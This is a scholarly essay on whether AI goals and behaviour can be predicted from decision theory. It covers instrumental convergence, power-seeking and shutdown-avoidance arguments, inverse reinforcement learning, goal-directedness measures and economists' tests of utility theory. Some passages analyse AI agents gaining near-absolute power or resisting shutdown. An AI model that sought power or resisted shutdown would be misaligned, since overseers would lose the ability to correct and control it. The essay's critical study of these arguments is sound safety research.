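Tarsney similarly concludes that, in the real world, if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, most expected utility maximisers will find it tempting, unless their prospects are already very good or the downsides are very large. If many agents keep each other in check, as people do now, we may learn relatively little from convergence. One agent's power in this sense also needn't leave others with less. When a group of friends order a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, all of them have absolute power over the toppings.

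### Having power and pursuing it

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence infers that an agent will probably pursue something from the claim that it would be useful to the agent. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the claim about usefulness Goal Realization and the claim about pursuit Goal Pursuit. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents will probably pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says that Turner and colleagues prove theorems about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that agents will gather resources at others' expense.

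Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that we can say whether an action promotes a goal only by comparing it with some alternative. Trying to acquire extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but agents will rarely face only those two options. The more worrying comparison is between extreme and moderate resources, and for many goals, trying to acquire extreme resources is no better than trying to acquire moderate ones. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

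Bostrom's examples are open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more resources always seem to help. Sharadin replies that extreme resources may be useful to have but not worth pursuing, because pursuing them is harder and can fail in worse ways. In the case of the bid for control, every agent would like to have control, but whether it makes the bid depends on p and on its utilities.

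Sharadin shows that Bostrom hasn't established that most AI systems will have open-ended goals, but not that most will have modest ones. As with Bales's two chess-playing agents, we can't tell from the axioms which kind of system developers will build.

### Are goals spread evenly?

All these results about random agents assume some symmetry between outcomes. Thorstad objects that counting rearrangements of an agent's values does little to predict what it will do. Suppose someone assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the road and −100 to robbing her. If we swap the numbers, we get a robber, but this doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements put a crime at the top, but the person is no more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues accept in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than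 others in practice.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, we give up the assumption that each state outside shutdown counts separately, which is what made shutdown look unattractive.

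For most goals that people can think of, the world outside shutdown does seem to contain more variety than a network of sheep-counting states. But this relies on a judgement about which differences AI systems will care about, and a symmetric draw was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

Symmetry reasonably expresses complete ignorance about one agent, but it isn't evidence about how goals are distributed among the agents that people build. Suppose a company runs a million copies of one trained model, and each copy comes to the fork with A on the left and B and C on the right. If the copies share the same goals, they will nearly all go the same way. The 2/3 is our confidence that they will go right, not the proportion of copies we should expect to do so. After watching one copy, we could predict most of the others without assuming that goals are drawn at random.

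We also know something about a system's likely goals, because developers choose what to train it to do. Training may not give the system the goals they intended, and Turner and Tadepalli note that a trained agent needn't have its reward as its goal. But training doesn't select goals with equal probability from all possible goals. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused. The answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act, but treating the system's goals as randomly drawn leaves out such evidence about the particular system.

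Suppose that, given how developers trained an agent, we have reason to be 90% confident that it prefers being shut down on request to any alternative. In the other 10% of cases we know nothing about its goals, so we draw them at random. If there are two alternatives to shutdown, the agent resists with a probability of 10% × 2/3, or about 7%. This probability rises to almost 10% with a thousand alternatives, but it can never exceed 10%. If the training justified only 50% confidence, the probability would be 33% with two alternatives and almost 50% with a thousand.

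## Why observed behaviour does not settle an agent's goals

A forecaster can try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour instead of drawing them at random. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, does this by looking for a reward that would make the observed behaviour optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the behaviour that earns the most of it. If this worked, it would supply the utility function that the axioms do not specify.

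Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. A reward function qualifies if, in every situation, the agent's action leads to at least as much total reward as any alternative would if the agent then behaved as usual. A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, just as a constant utility function fits the twitching robot, so we can never rule out that an agent is indifferent to everything just by watching it.

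Ng and Russell responded by choosing among the rewards that fit the behaviour, preferring those that make the agent's action much better than the next best one and that are zero in most states. This method selects a reward, but we have no reason, from the behaviour alone, to think it is the right one.

### Moving the walls

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that some of the ambiguity is harmless. As with utilities, changing the zero or the unit of the rewards doesn't affect the agent's choices in any environment. The ambiguity is harmful when two rewards would lead to the same choices in the environment we have watched but different choices in another.

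In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x and stays there. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on one of its routes. To find out, the experimenter moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4. If the agent now goes to y and stays, y must be worth something to it. With a discount factor of 0.8 per step, a reward that starts seven steps earlier counts almost five times as much, so y must be worth at least 21% of x, ignoring anything the agent collects on the way.

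Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can design any environment needs few of them to estimate an agent's rewards. The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states by making it choose between pairs of states. Gambles between these two then locate each remaining state, just as we placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. For a hundred states, about two dozen environments would locate every reward to within a thousandth of the range.

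They also simulated an agent on a 10 × 10 grid, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The best method that used only one maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

The method assumes that the agent behaves optimally and that the experimenter can set up the necessary choices. Nobody could offer an AI agent a real gamble between the best and worst futures it can imagine, so its preferences over the outcomes that forecasters care about most are the hardest to measure this way.

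### Rewards that come apart later

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of data the same. One such change, potential shaping, assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Over a long path the additions cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Potential shaping therefore leaves the agent's optimal behaviour the same in every environment with discount rate γ, so a forecaster can ignore it.

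Other changes are invisible only until the environment changes. Suppose a courier robot can take a tunnel to the west depot, which is worth 4 to it, or a bridge. Traffic on the bridge is such that the robot ends up at the north depot half the time and at the south depot half the time. We see it take the bridge. Later, roadworks send bridge traffic north nine times in ten. Two possible reward functions give these expected rewards:

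| Reward function | Bridge before | Bridge after | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| North 10, south 0 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| North 0, south 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Both explain the robot's original behaviour equally well, but after the roadworks the robot keeps using the bridge under one and switches to the tunnel under the other. If north is worth n and south is worth 10 − n, the bridge is worth 5 before the roadworks, whatever n is. Afterwards it is worth 1 + 0.8n, which can be any number because n can. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the likely results of an action change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly may give that action any expected value in the new environment. Their result assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads.

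We could settle the courier's case by making it choose directly between north and south, but even direct comparisons can leave some of an agent's goals unknown. Suppose we knew all of an agent's preferences between lotteries over the histories possible in one environment, and those preferences satisfied von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Skalse and colleagues show that we still wouldn't know the rewards for moves the agent can't make there. For example, if the agent has no access to its own off switch, these preferences needn't reveal how much it would gain by disabling the switch.

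Random mistakes can help an observer infer an agent's goals. An agent that always takes the better of two actions reveals only which one it prefers. If it makes fewer mistakes when the difference in value is larger, its error rate also reveals the size of that difference. Under the usual formula, an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time values A one unit more than B. For agents that make such errors, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that watching them in two environments is typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the environments differ in the right way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion, but notes that people don't follow this idealised model.

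What we can infer about an agent's goals also depends on the environments in which we observe it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two environments with the same true reward. The reward learnt in the first also worked in the second, but the reward learnt in the second could fail in the first, even with unlimited feedback from the second.

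### Known goals and unknown beliefs

Suppose we know what an agent wants, and it pursues this goal perfectly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that we may still be unable to predict from its past behaviour what it will do in a new situation, because we don't know what it believes about that situation.

In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, to help as many patients as possible. Two in five patients naturally have good blood pressure. A works for all of them and B for half. Among the other patients, each treatment works for one in three. The AI knows all this. Now suppose every patient also takes a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure.

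We can't assume that A will now work for everyone, because the patients who had good blood pressure all along may differ in other ways, such as fitness. We can't tell from the data how either treatment would work for the other 60% once their blood pressure is good. A could therefore work for 40% to 100% of patients, and B for 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the patients that match all the original data. In one, A works for 80% and B for 20%. In the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%. The AI could believe either model, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose.

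The forecast improves if the new situation was common in the old data. Let q be the share of patients who naturally had good blood pressure, and suppose the success rates in this group stay the same. Then A works for at least q of all patients, and B for at most 1 − q/2. If q is above 2/3, A is better under every model that fits the data, and we can predict that the AI will choose it. With more than two treatments, we might only be able to rule some of them out, so the forecast is the set of treatments that remain. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if we can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if we can rule out all but one.

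### When the agent may be making mistakes

So far we have assumed that we know how well the agent pursues its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all of the agent's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour.

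Suppose an AI agent that books travel often chooses tight connections, which its users then miss. The natural explanation is that it wants them to arrive early but underestimates delays. Now let R be a reward function that gives 1 for whatever booking the agent actually makes in each situation, and 0 for any other booking. Three other accounts fit its behaviour perfectly:

| Account | Reward function | Planner |
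|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | R | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Perfect minimiser | −R | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Fixed routine | 0 everywhere | Makes the same bookings whatever the reward |

We can describe the booking agent as a perfect maximiser in the same way as Shah's twitching robot, using a reward R that gives 1 to the booking it actually makes and 0 to all others. We can also describe it as a perfect minimiser of −R, because its actual booking then scores −1 and all others score 0. Armstrong and Mindermann go further and prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, the planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

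Preferring the simplest account of an agent does little to rule out any of the three in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account lets us work out the agent's behaviour by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines of code then produce each of the three accounts from that behaviour. Each is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest account possible.

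The natural explanation probably isn't that short, because it has to specify how badly the agent underestimates delays, and perhaps at which airports. Another explanation, in which the agent wants its users to arrive late and plans in exactly the opposite way, is almost the same length, so we can't tell which is right by preferring the simpler one.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the accounts in the table are close to the simplest possible, but only conjecture that the natural explanation of human behaviour is much more complex. They support the conjecture with examples such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full account of a person would have to specify why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proof also assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language that expresses the natural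 explanation in a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation.

Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve this problem, because a maximiser of R and a minimiser of −R behave identically in all of them. But for the same reason, a forecaster doesn't always need to tell the two agents apart. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to predict. They want to learn a person's goals in order to help that person, and getting the sign wrong would be disastrous for that purpose.

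The problem affects forecasts when the agent changes. Suppose the developers release a new version of the booking agent that has the same goal but estimates delays correctly. If the goal is to arrive early, the new version will leave more time between flights, but if the goal is tight connections for their own sake, it will go on booking them. Omohundro hoped to predict systems that had improved themselves many times, and for that we would need to know which of their present habits are mistakes.

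Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour requires "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what somebody else wants. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) make one such assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, where they specify in advance how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. They then keep only the rewards compatible with all the demonstrators. This set can only shrink as data arrive, but they may discard the true reward if a demonstrator falls further short than they assumed. Researchers who jointly fit preferences and decision errors to language models must also make such assumptions.

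### When the agent misreads its options

An AI system can also have sensible preferences and plan well, but misunderstand what it has been offered. Kops and Tsakas ask in *Choice via AI* (2026) when we can recover both its preferences and its interpretation of the task from its recommendations. In their example, someone asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation, and the AI recommends one from a political science journal because it interprets "economics" too broadly.

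Kops and Tsakas first assume only that if the AI considers an option when it sees a short list, it also considers that option when it sees a longer list containing the short one. If it recommends y from the short list and a different option x from the longer one, it must prefer x to y, because it was still considering y. Kops and Tsakas prove that a strict ranking and a misreading that fits this assumption can explain all the recommendations if and only if these inferred preferences never form a cycle.

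Observed behaviour may leave much of an agent's preference ranking undetermined. For example, an assistant might recommend the Thai restaurant whenever it is on the list and the Italian one otherwise, even if the list contains only the Greek one. We can infer that it prefers Thai to Italian, but not where it ranks Greek. It may rank Greek last, or it may rank Greek first and never realise that Greek is available.

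Kops and Tsakas then add the condition that the AI treats one list as part of another only if it really is. With this condition, which they call double monotonicity, we can fully recover both the AI's ranking and its reading of the lists. The only misreading it allows is a consistent relabelling of the options. Suppose the assistant ranks Thai above Italian and Italian above Greek, but reads "Thai" as Italian, "Italian" as Greek and "Greek" as Thai. Offered Thai and Italian, it recommends Italian, and we might wrongly conclude that it prefers Italian to Thai. But if we also give it lists with only one restaurant, its answers show how it reads each name, and we can tell that it was really choosing Italian over Greek.

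The condition is very strong. A relabelling never changes the number of options on a list, so the condition excludes an AI that interprets "economics" too broadly, which was the problem that motivated the model. Checking the condition also requires a recommendation for every possible list, and ten options make 1,023 lists.

Kops and Tsakas prove that we can't infer anything about the AI's preferences just from the fact that it always recommends something on the list, since it might read every list as containing only the option it recommends. If it also meets their first condition, about short and long lists, then it must be reading every list correctly, and we can infer its whole ranking from its choices.

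### Measuring goal-directedness

A forecaster may not need to know the agent's true goal if some goal predicts its behaviour well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Two groups of researchers have turned this idea into a measurement.

Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018) compares two explanations of an object that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons, with occasional errors. A "device" moves by habit, based on its last move and whatever is in front of it. Orseau and colleagues give each explanation a starting probability of 1/2 and update it using Bayes' rule. When the object went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured an agent by almost a thousand to one. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, the device explanation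 was much more probable.

Whether an object is better explained as an agent or a device depends on which goals the researchers allow. One object set off towards the magenta balloon and then turned to the green one. A device explained this better than an agent with a single goal, but when Orseau and colleagues also allowed agents that switch goals, a goal-switching agent explained it far better than either. Another object moved at random for 100 steps, and the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device. Both explanations predicted its moves slightly worse than guessing with equal odds, so the 92% means only that the device explanation did better than the agent explanation.

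MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random behaviour instead. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The goal-based model assumes that the mouse takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the utility of the action's result and β measures how reliably the mouse pursues it. The value of β that fits best is ln 2, which gives a probability of 0.8 of moving towards the cheese. The score is the average log probability that this model assigns to the mouse's moves, minus the same average for a coin toss:

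0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time still scores 0.19, because β can be negative. This is fine for prediction, since a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that reliably seeks it.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid Shah's construction by restricting what the utility function can be about. If it could be about the mouse's own movements, any mouse with fixed habits would get the maximum score. For the same reason, they say it wouldn't be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. But a high score doesn't show that assuming a goal predicts behaviour better than a simple rule does. A mouse that turns towards cheese by reflex also scores 0.69, and Orseau and colleagues'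 method might well classify it as a device.

The score also applies only to the situations where researchers measured it. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical agents can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. A goal may also predict behaviour well only because it coincides with the real one. As long as the cheese is always next to a lamp, a mouse that seeks light gets the same score for seeking cheese as a mouse that does seek cheese.

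With language models, researchers also have to distinguish a weak goal from a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a model's capabilities from subtasks, then measures how far the model uses them in the full task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grids towards a goal square. The model did worse on harder grids, but about equally well when they changed a grid without making it harder, as one would expect if it was pursuing the goal and not repeating memorised moves. They still concluded that behavioural tests weren't enough, and that researchers also need to examine how the model represents its goal internally.

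## How well the axioms predict people

Economists have tested people's choices against the axioms for decades, far longer than anyone has tested AI systems. We can use their data to see how well consistency alone predicts people's choices, and how much the predictions improve with added assumptions about what people want. The share of people who pass a consistency test doesn't measure either, because the test might be easy enough for almost anyone to pass.

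### Tests that random shoppers pass

Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on tea and coffee. Tea costs $1 a kilo and coffee $2 in week 1, and the prices swap in week 2. GARP tests whether some utility function fits the purchases. The shopper violates it only by spending less than a third of the money on the cheaper good in both weeks. If the shopper splits the money at random each week, with every split equally likely, this happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so eight out of nine random shoppers pass.

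If the shopper has $25 in week 2 and spends it all, they can't fail the test, whatever they buy. Anything they buy that week would have cost at least $12.50 at week 1 prices, which is more than they could afford in week 1, so the two purchases can't form a cycle. Real households can face many budgets like these if their incomes grow while relative prices hardly change.

The economist Stephen Bronars proposed a way to measure this problem in 1987. Simulated shoppers choose at random from the budgets that real shoppers faced, and the share who violate GARP is the power of the test. In the example, the power is 11% when the shopper has $10 in both weeks and zero when the shopper has $25 in week 2. If the shopper faces each of the two $10 budgets five times, the power rises to 75%, and if ten times, to 97%. It rises because one careless purchase at each set of prices is enough to create a cycle,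 and repeating the budgets gives random shoppers more chances to make those purchases.

The power also depends on how the simulated shoppers choose. If they always spend between 40% and 60% of their money on each good, none of them fails the test, however often they face these two budgets. A power of 97% therefore means that the test would catch 97% of shoppers who choose in one particular random way. It could miss shoppers who have no utility function but choose differently.

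### Selten's measure

The economist Reinhard Selten combined the pass rate with the difficulty of the test in a single score, which he derived from a few axioms in 1991. As Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, explains it, the score is

m = r − a,

where r is the hit rate, the share of observations that the theory allows, and a is the area, the share of all possible outcomes that it allows. A theory that allows everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that allows nothing scores 0 − 0 = 0. A theory that picks its allowed outcomes at random also scores zero on average. In the example with two $10 budgets, GARP allows about 89% of what a random shopper might do, so even if every real shopper passes, it scores only 0.11.

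Cueva applies the measure to an experiment in which 96 people played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this version, one player moved first and the other responded. Before learning their roles, participants wrote down what they would do as first mover, how they would respond to cooperation, and how they would respond to defection. These three choices allow eight possible plans.

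| What the theory assumes people care about | Plans allowed | Hit rate | Area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own payoff | 1 | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.010 |
| Their own payoff and, to some extent, the other player's | 3 | 0.219 | 0.375 | −0.156 |
| Their own payoff and what would happen if both players acted alike | 3 | 0.552 | 0.375 | 0.177 |

All three theories describe people as maximising a utility function, so their scores differ only because their utility functions depend on different things. Cueva also had to specify what the first movers believed about the other player, and assumed their beliefs matched how often people actually cooperated.

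The winning theory still describes these people badly. It excludes always defecting, which a third of them chose. When Cueva turns the theory into probabilities, each plan it allows gets about 28% and each of the others about 3%. The average log probability of the plans people chose is lower under these probabilities than if all eight plans were equally likely. Selten's measure doesn't show this problem because it counts every miss equally, however unlikely the theory made the chosen plan. The same theory does better than equal probabilities when Cueva assumes that people sometimes make mistakes, but less often when they would lose more by them.

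Beatty and Crawford (2010), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, applied Selten's measure to a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers. They found that it can radically change how successful the theory of utility maximisation appears. Suppose, for example, that 95% of households in one survey pass GARP, but 90% of random shoppers with the same budgets would pass too. The theory scores 0.05. In another survey, only 40% of households pass, but only 2% of random shoppers would, so the theory scores 0.38. It is much more informative about the second group of households, although most of them violate it.

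### How close a theory comes

Selten's measure is less useful for theories that predict exact numbers. A formula with three adjustable parameters can produce only a vanishingly small share of all possible answers to 25 questions, so its area is zero. But the formula might still come very close to almost any set of answers, and then a good fit would be weak evidence for it.

*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) therefore measures distances. It uses an experiment from Zurich in which people reported the certain sum they considered as good as each of 25 lotteries with two possible prizes. One lottery offered a 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs and otherwise nothing. Its average payout was 19 francs, but people valued it at 15.16 francs on average.

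Their first measure is predictive completeness, the share of the achievable improvement in prediction that a theory delivers:

(baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

The lowest achievable error is above zero because people give different answers about the same lottery, while the theory makes the same prediction for everyone. The baseline, which predicts that people value each lottery at its average payout, had a mean squared error of 98.3. The lowest achievable error was about 61.9, and prospect theory's error on held-out answers was about 63.8. Prospect theory's predictive completeness is therefore 0.95.

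Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, replaces probabilities with weights that typically make small chances count for more and large chances for less. Weighting probabilities this way violates the independence axiom. The version Fudenberg and colleagues test has two parameters for the weights and one for how quickly the value of extra money declines.

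To measure restrictiveness, they generate 100 sets of random answers. The answers must lie between the two prizes and satisfy dominance, which means that improving a prize or raising the chance of the better one never lowers a lottery's value. They fit the theory to each set and divide its error by the baseline's. Restrictiveness is the average of this ratio. It is 0 if the theory can fit any such answers perfectly, and 1 if it never does better than the baseline.

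| Theory | Parameters | Predictive completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 3 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Prospect theory with probability weights only | 2 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The last column shows how poorly each model fits random answers that satisfy dominance. Prospect theory's restrictiveness of 0.29 means that it delivers on average 71% of the achievable improvement for these random answers, compared with 95% for real ones. Its fit to real answers therefore reflects something about people, but less than one would infer from the 95% alone. Expected utility delivers 19% for random answers and 18% for real ones, so in this experiment it fits real people no better than it fits random answers.

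This result depends on a particular formula, in which z francs have utility z^α, as well as on the axioms. For a 95% chance of 20 francs, the formula gives a value of 20 × 0.95^(1/α), which matches the observed 15.16 francs only if α is about 0.185. But then an even chance of 20 francs would be worth only about half a franc. The axioms allow other utility functions that could fit both lotteries better. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a study in which a neural network learned the utility function from people's choices between lotteries, and adding probability weights then improved the predictions only slightly. However, a forecaster who allows any utility function needs much more data to find the right one.

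The scores also depend on which questions researchers ask. Fudenberg and colleagues put prospect theory's restrictiveness at 0.50 for lotteries with three prizes instead of two, so a good fit there would be more impressive. Liang reports that economic models come close to the best achievable predictions for simple lotteries and for average cooperation in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, but fall well short for lotteries with unknown probabilities and for people's first moves in games. Researchers have used algorithms to search for lotteries on which people would violate expected utility theory. The algorithms found Allais's paradox, as well as violations that nobody had documented, and experiments with people confirmed them.

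### Parameter values from earlier studies

Fudenberg and colleagues score each theory with the parameters that best fit the people in the experiment. A forecaster who meets new people doesn't have these parameters, but may know what earlier studies found. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) tests how well a theory predicts with only that knowledge. Einsiedler turns earlier estimates into a probability distribution over parameter values, draws values from it at random, and scores the resulting predictions on the answers of the 179 people in the Zurich experiment, without fitting any parameters to those answers.

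The distributions for expected utility and prospect theory come from a meta-analysis of 812 estimates in 166 papers. One of those papers analysed the Zurich data, so the test isn't fully independent, but a single paper has little influence on the averages. Einsiedler also tests disappointment aversion, in which people can give the better prize less weight than its probability because they dislike being disappointed.

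The baseline here is the midpoint between the two prizes, which is easier to beat than the average payout. Expected utility therefore scores much higher than it did for Fudenberg and colleagues. A negative score means the predictions were worse than the midpoint.

| Theory | Fitted to these people | Values from earlier studies | Share kept | Values drawn evenly from the permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
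| Prospect theory | 0.97 | 0.64 | 66% | −0.50 |
| Expected utility | 0.62 | 0.52 | 85% | −0.21 |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.63 | 0.02 | 3% | −0.83 |

Disappointment aversion and expected utility fit the data equally well. But predicting these people's behaviour from earlier estimates of disappointment aversion would have worked hardly better than guessing the midpoint. Expected utility keeps the largest share of its fitted score when used for prediction, although prospect theory still predicts better in absolute terms.

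Most of expected utility's success comes from the simple assumption that people value each lottery at its average payout. This assumption, which is expected utility with α = 1, scores 0.49. Using earlier estimates of α instead adds only 0.03.

Einsiedler also tests dominance on its own, which is the closest thing in the study to a weak axiom, since anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers more money satisfies it. A prediction rule drawn at random from all those that satisfy dominance scores −1.43. Even if we were certain that people obey dominance, we would predict them far worse by picking one of these rules at random than by predicting the midpoint.

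A forecaster could do better by averaging the predictions of many rules instead of picking one. When prospect theory's parameters are drawn evenly from the permitted range, a single draw scores −0.50 on average, but the average prediction scores 0.81. The figures are −0.21 and 0.30 for expected utility, and −0.83 and 0.06 for disappointment aversion. The low scores for single draws therefore show how much the permitted rules disagree, and averaging removes some of this error without any more knowledge of people. But 0.81 still depends on prospect theory's formula and on the range that Einsiedler chose for its parameters.

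### What the formulas leave open

Einsiedler measures restrictiveness with random answers that needn't satisfy dominance. On this scale, a theory that can match any answers scores 0, one that always predicts the midpoint scores 0.25, and one that always predicts one of the two prizes scores 1. Dominance scores 0.05, prospect theory 0.14, disappointment aversion 0.28 and expected utility 0.34.

None of the 1,000 random sets of answers satisfied dominance, so dominance has an area close to zero and would count as extremely demanding on Selten's measure. But every random set was close to one that does satisfy dominance, so the axiom rules out very little for a forecaster who wants to know roughly how people will value a lottery.

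Einsiedler concludes that the formulas generally rule out little conceivable behaviour. This is clearly right for dominance and prospect theory, but less clear for expected utility, whose best fit to random answers is on average worse than the midpoint's.

Earlier estimates exclude most of what the formulas leave open: 95% for prospect theory, 94% for disappointment aversion and 81% for expected utility. A figure of 95% means that the estimates narrow down the theory's possible predictions as much as confining them to a twentieth of their range would. Einsiedler combines the two sources of restrictiveness by multiplying what each leaves open. For prospect theory this gives

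1 − (1 − 0.140) × (1 − 0.949) = 0.956.

Disappointment aversion also has a restrictiveness of 0.956, and expected utility has 0.877. Fudenberg and colleagues had found that the theory that fitted best also excluded least. With parameter values from earlier studies, however, prospect theory predicts best and excludes at least as much as the other two. Its lead over expected utility in restrictiveness depends partly on how we combine the contributions of the formula and the parameter values, but it would disappear only if we gave the formula at least five times as much weight.

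These forecasts therefore rely heavily on hundreds of earlier measurements of people. Someone predicting a new kind of agent has the same formulas but no such measurements.

### Individuals and larger stakes

The scores so far measure how well each theory does when it makes one prediction for everybody. Einsiedler also tests whether each theory can predict the spread of people's answers when its parameters vary from person to person. The baseline now treats every sum between the two prizes as equally likely. With the best-fitting mix of parameters, prospect theory scores 0.89 and expected utility 0.19. Expected utility scores lower because no mix of risk attitudes in its formula produces answers as varied as the real ones. The gap narrows if the theories also allow for random errors in people's answers.

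Einsiedler then used some of each person's answers to predict that person's other answers. Expected utility and disappointment aversion predicted these less accurately than the group's average answer to the same lottery did. Fitting a utility function to an agent's past choices can therefore be a worse way to predict that agent than knowing how similar agents behave.

The same people also valued 25 lotteries in which they could only lose money. When Einsiedler fitted the theories to these answers, they did about as well as before or better, with prospect theory scoring 0.98 and expected utility 0.59. But with parameter values from earlier studies of losses, prospect theory scored −0.29 and expected utility −0.51. The earlier estimates for gains gave almost the same result.

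The main reason is that people were more cautious about the two largest losses than the formula for the value of money allows. Predicting the average payout, which has no parameters to estimate, worked better. It scored 0.44 averaged over gains and losses, compared with 0.17 for prospect theory with earlier estimates. Estimates from many earlier studies were therefore not enough to predict how these people would value large losses.

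More flexible methods may do even worse when the questions change. Liang describes a co-authored study that trained economic models and machine-learning algorithms on one set of lotteries and tested them on others. The algorithms predicted better within a set, but the economic models predicted better when the new lotteries differed from those in the training data. A restrictive formula can therefore help predict unfamiliar choices, but only if its restrictions hold for those choices.

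### Training a forecaster on consistent shoppers

Aguiar and Kashaev take another approach, which doesn't require a formula for utility. They use data from an experiment in which 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three investments at varying prices. Only 20 satisfied GARP, but a random chooser would almost certainly fail with so many budgets and such varied prices. If the test's area is close to zero, GARP scores about 0.13 on Selten's measure, slightly more than the 0.11 it would get if everyone passed the test with two $10 budgets.

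The table compares the errors of the forecasting model Chronos-2 before and after training on 50,000 simulated shoppers who never violate GARP. Error is the average distance between the predicted and actual purchase.

| Choices predicted | Original model's error | Error after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 1 | 20.5 | 14.1 | 31% |
| Next 5 | 17.0 | 14.0 | 17% |
| Next 10 | 16.8 | 13.9 | 17% |
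| Next 15 | 17.3 | 14.2 | 18% |

The error after training is almost the same in every row. The 31% reduction for the next choice is larger only because the original model did unusually badly on that choice, and that figure comes from a single choice per person, so the other three rows are a better guide to how much training helped. Even after training, the typical forecast missed by about 31% of the size of the purchase.

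When predicting ten choices, the trained model did better than the original for 121 of the 154 people and worse for the other 33. It tended to do better for people with a higher CCEI, an index of how closely someone's choices satisfy GARP. The correlation was 0.46, which Aguiar and Kashaev consider too weak to decide whom to use the model on. They also cite other researchers' evidence that a person's CCEI depends heavily on how an experimenter measures it.

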